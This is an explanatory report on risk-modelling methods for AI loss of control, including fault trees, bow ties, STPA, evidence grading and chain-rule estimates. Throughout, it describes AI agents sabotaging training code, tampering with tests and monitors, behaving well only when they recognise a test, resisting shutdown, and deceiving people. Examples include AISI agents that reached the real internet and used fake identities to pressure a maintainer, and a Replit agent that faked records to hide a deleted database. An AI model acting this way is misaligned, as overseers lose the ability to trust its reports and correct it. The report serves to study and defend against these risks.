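Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree in which AI takeover requires six conditions. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, people build an AI that can start the process, containment fails, humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI doesn't make them safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain. They also assumed, for the sake of the analysis, that humanity's loss of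 control over its own future was not in itself a catastrophe. A fault tree contains only pathways to the outcome chosen as its top event, so theirs omits any that end in a permanent but peaceful loss of control.

### Bow ties

A bow-tie diagram has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive barriers stand between the causes and the event, and barriers that limit the damage stand between the event and its consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe it as a fault tree joined to an *event tree*, which branches forward from an event according to whether each safeguard works. In their example, the central event is that a human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent. One cause is a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and the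 preventive barriers include limits on computing power. A consequence is that the agent acquires resources, and the barriers that limit the damage include internationally coordinated shutdown and incident response plans.

In the sabotage example, the central event could be altered code running in the successor's training. If a developer put all its effort into permissions and code review, its diagram would have many safeguards on the left and almost none on the right. The developer would have no outside tests of the successor and no rehearsed way to return to an earlier model.

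The method is simple enough to use in conversation. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) includes an interview script in which developers of AI agents pick a risk they have tried to reduce, place it at the centre of a blank diagram, and add causes, consequences and controls. The diagram's weakness is that it doesn't show who maintains each control, or whether anyone would notice if it stopped working.

### STPA on the sabotage example

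STPA builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, who treats an accident as a failure of control. Control here means any constraint on behaviour, such as a manager's order or a permission setting. A *controller* (a person, a team or a program) takes *control actions* to keep a process within safe limits. It receives feedback and chooses actions using its *process model*, which is its representation of the process's state. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

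The analyst first names the losses, which are the outcomes the people responsible consider unacceptable. In the sabotage example, the loss is that the developer relies on a successor that it cannot correct and that has an aim nobody chose. Hazards are states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI developer and listed eight hazards. In the one that closely fits the sabotage example, the agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the developer uses to judge it.

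Carlucci and colleagues reverse a hazard to get a safety constraint, which they write at three levels. For this hazard, the developer must keep the tests independent of the agent. If the agent has influenced the tests anyway, the developer must detect this and stop using them. If staff have already made decisions based on those tests, the developer must find those decisions and reassess the model. An analyst thinking only about how to block the agent might write only the first of these constraints.

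The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who constrains whom. Here, a regulator sets duties for the company, the board sets limits for the safety team, and the safety team sets the agent's permissions and decides whether the successor can be deployed. A monitoring system watches the agent, and the agent writes the training code. Feedback goes up the same chain, from logs to alerts, then to a report for the safety team, a paper for the board and a summary for the regulator. Each level receives a shorter account than the one below, so an error near the bottom can reach the top without anyone being able to spot it.

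The analyst then examines each control action for four kinds of failure. The controller may fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it is harmful, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table gives an example of each.

| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator orders the company to fix a weakness | It never gives the order | The company's summary omits the agent's part in writing the tests |
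| The safety team approves the successor for wide use | It approves when it should refuse | The report of clean test results is wrong |
| The monitoring system alerts staff to a suspicious change | The alert comes too late | The system reads the agent's work only after a session ends, and staff have already accepted the code |
| The board restricts the agent's permissions | It lifts the restriction too soon | Members take a few quiet months as proof of safety |

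The last step is to look for causes throughout the control loop. In the approval example, the report might be wrong because the agent wrote the tests, or out of date because staff tested an earlier version of the successor. The team might also have an accurate report and approve the successor anyway because the launch date is close. STPA also covers correct decisions that have no effect. The team might refuse approval while another department that already has access keeps using the successor. Or the refusal might take effect only after the successor has written code that other systems now run. These causes need different remedies. Independent tests, for example, would not stop the other department from using the successor.

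### Two failures that a model-centred pathway misses

One organisational failure is that nobody has clear authority to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues pieced together a developer's control structure from company safety frameworks, technical reports and laws. The structure included an executive who could authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the documents named nobody who could pause or restrict that use. They also named nobody responsible for reporting incidents to the regulator or for the policy on what the agent may access. Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may have assigned these roles without publishing them. But incident reporting is a legal duty in California, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for it.

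Mylius describes an invented scenario in which staff detect an agent trying to send code out of the company but delay shutting it down, because research leaders want the work finished and security staff lack the authority to overrule them. In the sabotage example, the monitor might also catch the tampering. An analyst whose pathway covered only the model would mark it as blocked at that point, even though staff might still delay acting.

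Safeguards can also weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with a companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work combine. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and delete alerts that have never caught anything. The agent produces more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressure to save time drives them all. Safeguards that looked independent may then all miss the same problem. A new model can create this weakness overnight if the monitoring is still tuned to its predecessor.

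Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data from a company, so they could not confirm that this drift happens. Their work does show what an inspector should look for.

### Barrett and colleagues' list of causes

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, turned the last steps of STPA into a reusable table of prompts. (This Barrett is not the co-author of the 2016 fault tree.) They took a simple control loop, in which people oversee a system containing an AI, and asked how an advanced AI could make each part fail.

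Several of the causes they found don't require a misaligned AI. Overseers may know that they should take a system offline but refuse because their organisation depends on it. Governments may relax a rule after a period in which only luck prevented accidents, or people may act more slowly than the system does. Other causes involve the AI's aims, such as an AI that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. The overseers' process model is then wrong, and they keep making decisions that would be sensible only if the AI always behaved as it does in tests.

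Barrett and colleagues tried out the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in private chats. Staff check the agent by sampling both flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, the agent can predict which conversations staff will sample, and behaves well only on those. In a less obvious one, the agent has found better signs of a threat than the keywords it was given. When staff notice that it is ignoring the keywords, they order it to use them, which makes a missed bomb more likely. A list of things the model might do wrong would not include this failure, because the overseers' correction causes it.

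Barrett and colleagues report that the table was easy to use and that many of its rows fitted the case. This was their own assessment of an invented system, and they did not compare STPA with any other method. They considered only systems already in operation, and left out AI systems that modify their own training and the management and regulatory layers above the overseers. Their table can supply prompts for the sabotage example but does not cover it, because the example involves upper management and the training of a new model.

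### Sourbut on the levels above the company

*Engineering a Safer World* (Sourbut, 2026), an essay named after a book by Leveson, gives more weight to the upper layers. Sourbut worked on loss-of-control risk modelling at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024, and some of that work started from one of Leveson's generic diagrams of a control structure. Sourbut concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that no disaster has a single root cause. An analyst should therefore "think up the chain", from the agent and its monitoring to company management, then regulators and courts, and finally public debate.

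At every level, Sourbut asks whether the controller can observe what is happening, understand it, decide well and act. A company that relies on logs cannot see what an agent did if the agent falsified them. A regulator may receive good information but have too few people to analyse it. A control action can also be unsafe because it comes too late, which is a risk in a field that moves as fast as AI. Leveson would prefer company management to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in if it does not, but warns that standards can take years to change.

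Sourbut argues that AI differs from other technologies because a capable agent can affect any level of its own oversight. It could help lobby against a law or tamper with research. Even if the agent intends no such thing, automating research leaves fewer employees who might notice a problem and report it. Sourbut therefore sees loss of control as a breach at one level that makes breaches at other levels easier. This view adds a cause to the sabotage example that the control structure above does not include. The developer had the agent write training code, so fewer people now understand that code well enough to check it.

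In the essay, Sourbut argues for a way of looking at the problem and includes no results from the Institute's modelling. He also admits that choosing which systems to include is an art. An analyst who follows the chain upwards without a stopping rule will end up trying to model all of society.

### Where the methods fall short

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can prove a list of pathways is complete. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents. There is little evidence on how much more STPA finds when applied to AI than a good brainstorming session would. Mylius identified causes missing from a published safety argument about a research agent, but that argument was not meant to be exhaustive.

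STPA gives no probabilities either. With help from a language model, Carlucci and colleagues produced about 250 loss scenarios from a control structure with only three controllers, then grouped them into about 30 types. They declined to rank the results because they had no data on how often any of the events occurred. That was right given their evidence, but it leaves an official who can afford three safeguards with little idea which to choose. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the most suitable method where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. The official would still need experts to rank the scenarios.

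More fundamentally, engineers designed all three methods for systems that do not anticipate the analyst's barriers. An agent that understood its developer's safeguards could look for the easiest cut set, or find one action that defeats several barriers at once. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes people can broadly specify in advance how a system will fail, which is a poor fit for AI systems with general abilities. FRAM has a related weakness because it assumes everyone involved is doing their best in imperfect conditions.

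STPA works somewhat better here, since an analyst can list deliberately false feedback as a cause. Barrett and colleagues add that it already applies to organisations, whose members may also deceive. But an analyst who writes "the report may be false" still does not know how a clever agent would falsify it. To find out, a developer needs people or models that try to defeat the safeguards, as in the war game Hubinger proposed. They can use the STPA results to decide where to start.

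The best argument for STPA is that regulation can change control structures. A regulator can require a company to name someone with the power to stop a model, or to keep an agent away from the tests used to evaluate it, but it cannot rewrite a model's aims. Carlucci and colleagues distinguish duties that a company could meet with a detailed description from those that need figures over time, such as how long alerts wait for a response and how much agent-written code each reviewer handles. They propose publishing the totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because full figures could help an attacker.

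This defence works only if some arrangement of people and monitors can control a far more capable AI. Barrett and colleagues answer that even without such an arrangement, the analysis would be useful if it showed designers that they should not build the system.

### When each method is worth its cost

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could use. They "recommended" the bow tie because it is simple and focuses on controls. They gave STPA the weaker label "encouraged", though they noted that it was more comprehensive. That order makes sense for a team starting from nothing, because a bow tie may need only a meeting and quickly shows whether all the safeguards are on one side of the event.

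A fault tree is worth the extra work when the unwanted event is definite and someone has proposed a rule that might block every route to it. It is much less useful for a gradual handover of decisions. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees or bow ties for loss of control, partly because a gradual loss may have no identifiable trigger. That reason is good for a benefits agency that slowly loses its trained assessors, but weaker for the sabotage example, where the altered code either runs or does not.

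STPA takes the most work, though less than its reputation suggests. Mylius cites a pilot on service reliability at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that the company could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known about them earlier. That is little staff time for an AI developer whose agents write its training code, and Mylius suggests starting with one or two people and a single threat model. The developer can also use STPA to check its existing list of pathways. A government team without access to a company's staff cannot do a full analysis, but Carlucci and colleagues got further than they expected with public documents alone. Where those documents don't name a controller or describe a feedback channel, the team has a specific question to ask the company.

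## Judging the evidence that each step can happen

Safety engineering can fill gaps in a list of pathways, but a complete list may still contain steps that no AI system can take. The analyst therefore attaches evidence to each step and grades the evidence. The analyst also records which system, tools and setting each piece of evidence concerns, because a test of a chatbot reveals little about an agent that can edit training code.

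### Three questions about a test

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of AI systems. They asked whether each test measured the property its designers intended (construct validity), whether it covered all the important parts of that property (content validity), and whether the result would hold outside the test (external validity).

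A striking result can fall short on all three. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into simulated crises and found that models acted to avoid being shut down. But the models sometimes reasoned about what was good for their organisation, so the test may have measured problem-solving rather than a drive to survive. It covered only reactions to an immediate threat, not slower methods such as hiding abilities or gathering resources. The scenarios also made a harmful action the only way for a model to protect its goal, whereas real work usually offers other options.

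Three of the review's authors independently scored each study on each question as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote. Fixed rules then turned each study's scores into a grade for its evidence. Any score of "insufficient" made the grade speculative. Otherwise, two or more scores of "reasonable" made it highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on which way the result pointed, and fewer made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

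### The verdicts on eight properties

Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from published threat models. Some studies covered more than one property, giving 25 pairs of a study and a property.

| Property | Pairings for and against | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting without step-by-step direction | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Mostly harmless technical tasks |
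| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | No sustained replication against realistic obstacles |
| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a wrong goal learned in training | 1 for | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may have been random or inconsistent |
| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Cooperative subjects in controlled conditions |
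| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in the scoring used for training | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Artificial training or questionable prompts |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Contrived crises |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Models may have memorised public test questions |
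| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Prompts that strongly steered the models |

No study scored "reasonable" on external validity, so a study had to score "reasonable" on both of the other questions to reach the top grade. Only the study by Phuong and colleagues did. It found that models failed tests of situational awareness, so the best evidence in the review counts against one of the eight properties. Two weaker studies supported that property, which under the rules changed the overall verdict from highly to weakly implausible.

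The same label can cover very different amounts of evidence. "Weakly plausible" rests on seven pairings for strategic deception but only one for goal misgeneralisation. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can also discard information, because a positive result from an artificial test gets the same "speculative" label as no evidence.

All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, two agreed on another 29, and all three differed on one. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.24. That figure is low partly because the raters chose "proceed with caution" 79% of the time, which makes agreement by chance likely. A measure designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.67, which indicates substantial agreement. The raters had access to the same AI-written assessments of the studies, so their scores may not have been fully independent.

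Uuk and colleagues checked how the verdicts would change with a stricter or more generous rater. Under strict scoring, six of the eight properties would be speculative and situational awareness would be highly implausible. Strategic deception would remain weakly plausible, which makes it the firmest positive verdict. Under generous scoring, strategic deception and agency would both become highly plausible, and the verdict on situational awareness would reverse to weakly plausible. An analyst whose pathway depends on situational awareness should therefore not rely on the headline verdict.

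The choice of studies probably favoured positive results, because the team preferred influential work and null results attract less attention. The team also focused more on what systems can do than on what they are inclined to do. It left out passive loss of control, so the review does not help with the benefits agency example.

### What "weakly plausible" means

In this scheme, "weakly plausible" means that some evidence points towards a property but has serious limitations. It does not mean that the property is unlikely, because the quality of evidence can vary independently of how often a behaviour occurs. A well-designed test could show conclusively that a model tampers with its code once in a thousand runs, while a poor one could leave open whether it does so once or five hundred times.

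In a study of reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in under 1% of attempts, but further training did not eliminate it. The evidence is graded only "weakly plausible" because the training was artificial. A better experiment could raise the grade even if it found the same rate.

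Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", but only as a summary of the separate verdicts. They did not combine the eight properties into one estimate, because nobody knows whether a system with all of them would escape control. They add that the evidence for loss of control may look weaker than the evidence for misuse because loss of control has more complex causes.

The evidence for the most dangerous properties may never get much better. A responsible researcher will not let a model copy itself across the real internet to find out whether it can. A regulator who waits for a high grade on external validity may therefore not see one until an accident has happened.

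### Newer evidence on motive, capability and evasion

Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and the systems they assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers newer agents that developers were using internally and sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR names the developers as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR had access to non-public models and information, so its judgement is better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

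Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, divided the risk in a similar way and gave it a number. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the results:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

The three factors are multiplied on the assumption that all of them must be present. A model with no misaligned motive would score zero however capable it was, and a model with 0.5 on each factor would score 0.125. The actual scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17. These are positions on a scale, so 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control.

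To test whether the score predicted failures, Huang and colleagues ran each model through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and got past a monitor. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 13 models, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. Predictions for particular scenarios were weaker, with a correlation of 0.57.

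Capability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar capabilities. Switching on extended reasoning in three Qwen models raised their scores for misaligned motive by 18% to 33%. In a separate experiment on one model, training aimed at its weakest points, combined with a targeted monitor, cut its failure rate from 32% to 22%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected causes and the outcome changed too.

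The simulations are limited as evidence for the sabotage example because, in the cases Huang and colleagues published, the instructions gave the model a harmful objective or pushed it strongly towards one. A failure therefore shows that a model will go along with such an objective and hide it, but not that it would develop one by itself.

The models Huang and colleagues tested averaged 0.71 out of 1 on situational awareness, which also seems to conflict with the earlier verdict on that ability. Newer models may be better at it, but most of the tasks came from existing benchmarks, so memorised questions could have inflated this score too. The models averaged much lower on deliberate underperformance (0.18) and sabotage (0.21). Huang and colleagues conclude that recognising oversight does not necessarily lead a model to act against it.

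### Models that recognise a test

A less comfortable explanation for high awareness and low sabotage is that models may behave well because they recognise the test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often showed awareness of being evaluated in their written reasoning. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the two organisations also found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that unawareness increased it.

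Passing a test is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have failed it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an aligned model always passes, and that a misaligned one passes 20% of the time when it does not recognise the test. If the misaligned model never recognises the test, a pass is five times as likely from an aligned model. If it recognises the test three times out of four and always behaves well when it does, its chance of passing rises to 80% (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2). A pass is then only 1.25 times as likely from an aligned model, so it provides little reassurance.

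Test awareness can also make a bad result weaker evidence. A model that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may do things it would not do to real people, as may have happened in the Claude cybersecurity incidents.

Researchers can make tests more realistic, or change the signs that give a test away and see whether the model behaves differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a design for a related problem, telling sabotage from poor work. A model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company, as in the sabotage example. The researchers vary whether the project concerns safety and whether it threatens to replace the model. If the model did bad work only on safety projects, and the other projects were equally difficult, incompetence would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would still miss a model that recognised every version as a test and behaved well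 throughout.

### Incidents, quiet periods and theory

Real incidents provide evidence that no ethical experiment could. On 28 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Agents in that system were supposed to be solving a challenge on a simulated network, but some had started using the real internet.

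AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

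The test conditions made this more likely. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agents did not break out of their isolated environment, whereas OpenAI's models had done so before breaching Hugging Face.

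Judged by the three questions above, the incident has strong external validity because the targets were real people. It strongly supports the claim that an agent may deceive without being told to, but it is poor evidence of a hidden aim, because AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence with the task its staff had set. AISI also cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

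The figures do not give a reliable rate either, because the runs were not independent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Another 43 runs could therefore produce a very different number.

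Counts of incidents in ordinary use are even harder to interpret. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue for collecting them because tests may produce behaviours that never occur in real settings. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, they analysed over 180,000 transcripts from the social network X and identified nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising 4.9-fold. Eastern Eye reported that a UK government-backed project, the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Part of such a rise could come from more people using agents or posting about them, without any change in the models. These collections are more useful for showing that a behaviour occurs than for measuring how common it is.

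A period without reported incidents is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an incident. AISI's activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and the institute is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. In the sabotage example, successful tampering leaves a successor that passes its tests, so a compromised developer could go a year without reporting an incident, just as a safe one could.

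Theory can cover systems that nobody has built. The main theoretical argument is that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help an agent pursue almost any goal. Uuk and colleagues cite a proof by Turner and colleagues that, for most reward functions, the best strategy for a reinforcement learning agent involves keeping its options open. But the proof concerns optimal agents and does not establish what kind of agent training produces.

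Uuk and colleagues argue that weak results from current systems do not refute the theory, because the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. That is reasonable, but it means no test of a current system could count against the theory. An analyst who relies on theory for a step should write down what observation, at what level of capability, would change the grade.

### Grading the sabotage example

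The sabotage example depends on four steps: the agent has a hidden aim, it attempts the tampering, the safeguards miss it, and the developer cannot recover control. Under the same labels, the evidence for these steps is mixed.

| Step | Evidence that it can happen | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Deceptive behaviour that researchers trained into models survived safety training | Researchers put it there; ordinary training may not | Weakly plausible |
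| Attempt | AISI's agents used deception without instructions to do so | They were pursuing an assigned task | Speculative |
| Safeguards miss it | Auditors struggled to find planted sabotage | A developer may have other safeguards | Weakly plausible |
| Control not recovered | Some models disabled a shutdown script | The script was inside a contained test | Speculative |

The attempt gets the lower grade because the evidence conflicts. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covert underperformance. It is also the closest match to the third step, because the people planting the sabotage could intervene at any stage from designing an experiment to presenting its results.

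For the last step, the Institute for Security and Technology cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour in later tests, though some models still sabotaged the script. Disabling a script is much easier than stopping a company from withdrawing a model, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. The case for an unrecoverable loss therefore rests mostly on theory about more capable systems.

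The pathway as a whole is no better supported than its weakest step, so averaging the four grades would hide how weak that step is. The grades are more useful for deciding what to investigate next. Even without a misaligned model, a developer can learn something about the last step by timing how long staff take to withdraw a successor and return to the earlier version.

### Indicators fixed in advance

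These grades will go out of date as models and permissions change. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes keeping them current with *indications and warning*, a method that US intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. Analysts choose *indicators* in advance, which are behaviours that would signal movement towards a loss of control. An *indication* is a documented case of one of these behaviours. Choosing the indicators first makes it harder to explain away an awkward incident or to treat every odd output as a warning.

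The institute lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to 5, where the controls have failed. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments. The criteria for level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm.

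The levels are somewhat imprecise. The institute identifies deception, self-preservation and scheming in the case of the Replit agent, which deleted a database and then created over 4,000 fake records to cover it up. The case belongs at level 2 as an isolated incident, but it also combines three indicators with concealment and harm, which fits most of level 4. The wording doesn't make clear whether all of a level's criteria must apply. The institute takes no position on the current level. It also warns that the systems concerned may already be in wide use by level 4, and that future systems may fail in ways no indicator covers.

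A developer can avoid some of this ambiguity by tying indicators to the steps of one pathway. For the sabotage example, it could agree on these:

- **Hidden aim:** the agent's code differs in quality depending on whether it expects a review.
- **Attempt:** the agent changes training code outside its assigned task and omits the change from its report.
- **Safeguards miss it:** reviewers overlook more than an agreed share of the faults that the safety team plants each month.
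- **Control not recovered:** a rehearsed return to the earlier model takes longer than an agreed limit.

For each indicator, the developer should name a person to watch for it and decide beforehand what to do if it appears. An omitted change may be an honest mistake, so the developer should investigate a single case before changing a step's grade. It should also grade the steps again whenever it introduces a new model or widens an agent's permissions.

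## Estimating how likely a pathway is

An official choosing between safeguards, or deciding whether a risk is tolerable, may need a probability for each step of a pathway as well as a grade for the evidence. Combining the probabilities takes only simple arithmetic, but estimating them is much harder because nobody has observed the final harm and successful sabotage would leave little trace.

### The chain rule on the sabotage example

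To find the probability that every step in a chain happens, the analyst multiplies the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. For the sabotage example, this chain rule gives:

P(loss of control) = P(aim) × P(attempt, given the aim) × P(missed, given the attempt) × P(not recovered, given all three)

The figures in the table are invented and describe one developer over one year.

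| Step | Invented probability | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a hidden aim that tampering would serve | 0.10 | Alignment tests and expert judgement |
| It attempts the tampering | 0.20 | Simulated research tasks |
| The safeguards miss it | 0.30 | The share of planted faults that the safeguards overlook |
| The developer cannot recover control | 0.10 | Rehearsals of withdrawing a model |

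The product is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0006 a year, or about 1 in 1,700.

Each figure has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. Suppose the developer's records show that its safeguards miss 5% of ordinary coding mistakes. An analyst who used this 5% would get 0.0001, a sixth of the first answer. But an agent trying to hide a change could put it in a file that few people understand, or wait until reviewers were busy, so the record on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how often the safeguards would miss a deliberate change.

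The result is also very sensitive to errors in the inputs. With so little data, a threefold error in any one of them would not be surprising. If all four inputs are three times too high, the true figure is about 0.000007, or 1 in 135,000. If all four are three times too low, it is about 0.049, or 1 in 21, which is more than 6,500 times higher.

Those are the extremes. If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. If the threefold range for each input covers 90% of its plausible values, with errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the answer is about ninefold either way, from 0.00007 to 0.005. The average is about 0.0014, more than twice the central figure, because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it.

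In practice, the errors may well go in the same direction. An analyst who underestimates how deceptive AI agents can be will probably set the first three inputs too low. The realistic range is therefore wider than the ninefold one but narrower than the range between the extremes.

A developer can measure some inputs better than others. If it plants 100 faults and its safeguards miss 30, then, allowing for sampling error, the true miss rate is probably between about 22% and 40%, assuming the planted faults are as hard to find as an agent's would be. But the developer can't count hidden aims, because it has no reliable way to find them.

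### Safeguards that fail together

An analyst might use each safeguard's track record to estimate the share of sabotage attempts that go undetected. Suppose a human reviewer and an automated monitor each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attempts get past both.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a common cause defeats both, such as a misleading explanation of the code that the reviewer and the monitor both rely on. Each still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases each must miss about 5.3%:

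0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10

The share of attempts that both miss is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

If two safeguards share a weakness, both would miss about 5.3% of attempts, more than five times the figure for independent safeguards, although neither performs any worse by itself. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, since all three would still miss about 5.0% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for three independent safeguards.

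A developer that tested each safeguard separately would find a 10% miss rate in both situations. To tell the two situations apart, the developer has to run the safeguards on the same planted faults and count how often they miss the same ones.

After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this is "rarely justified". The abilities an AI system needs at different steps tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malicious code, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. The number of possible links between inputs grows quickly, from 6 among four inputs to 45 among ten. Estimating each link adds another uncertain number, which is a practical reason to keep a risk model small.

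### SaferAI's method

One of the two leading proposals that Jackson and colleagues compare comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate a distribution of annual harm from a scenario, using AI-assisted cyberattacks as an example.

The analyst starts by choosing scenarios. SaferAI listed attackers, targets and methods of attack, which gave 560 possible combinations. The team narrowed these down by asking which had happened before, which were realistic and where AI would make the most difference.

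The analyst then decomposes each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate:

annual risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

Keeping the number of attackers separate from the number of attempts matters because AI could bring in new criminals or let existing ones work faster. The probability of success is broken down further into the steps of the attack. More detail makes each question easier to answer, but a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody has listed, which an expert could allow for if asked only whether an attacker will get into a network. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack.

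Next, the analyst uses historical rates and case studies to estimate every quantity for attackers who do not use AI. This baseline lets the analyst estimate how much risk AI adds. As a check, the team falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert reviewer, who objected to all three.

Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert works alone at first, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, and each expert can revise their own before the team combines the results. A single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

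A *Bayesian network* connects the estimates. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. Where an attack needs every step to succeed, the network multiplies the probabilities. Where any one of several independent routes is enough, it uses:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The network can also represent a common cause. In the sabotage example, the agent's misleading explanation would have arrows to both the reviewer and the monitor, so the model would no longer treat their failures as independent. New evidence about one event also changes the estimates for events connected to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which also uses Bayesian networks, points out that they do not need a history of catastrophes. Without that history, however, experts have to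 supply the estimates it would have provided.

The last tool is *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws one value for each input from the experts' ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. In each run, Murray and colleagues take every value from the same expert. This keeps some of the correlation between errors, because a pessimist's estimates stay together instead of cancelling against an optimist's. Touzet and colleagues sum up the method's weakness as "garbage in, garbage out", since the simulation cannot improve its inputs.

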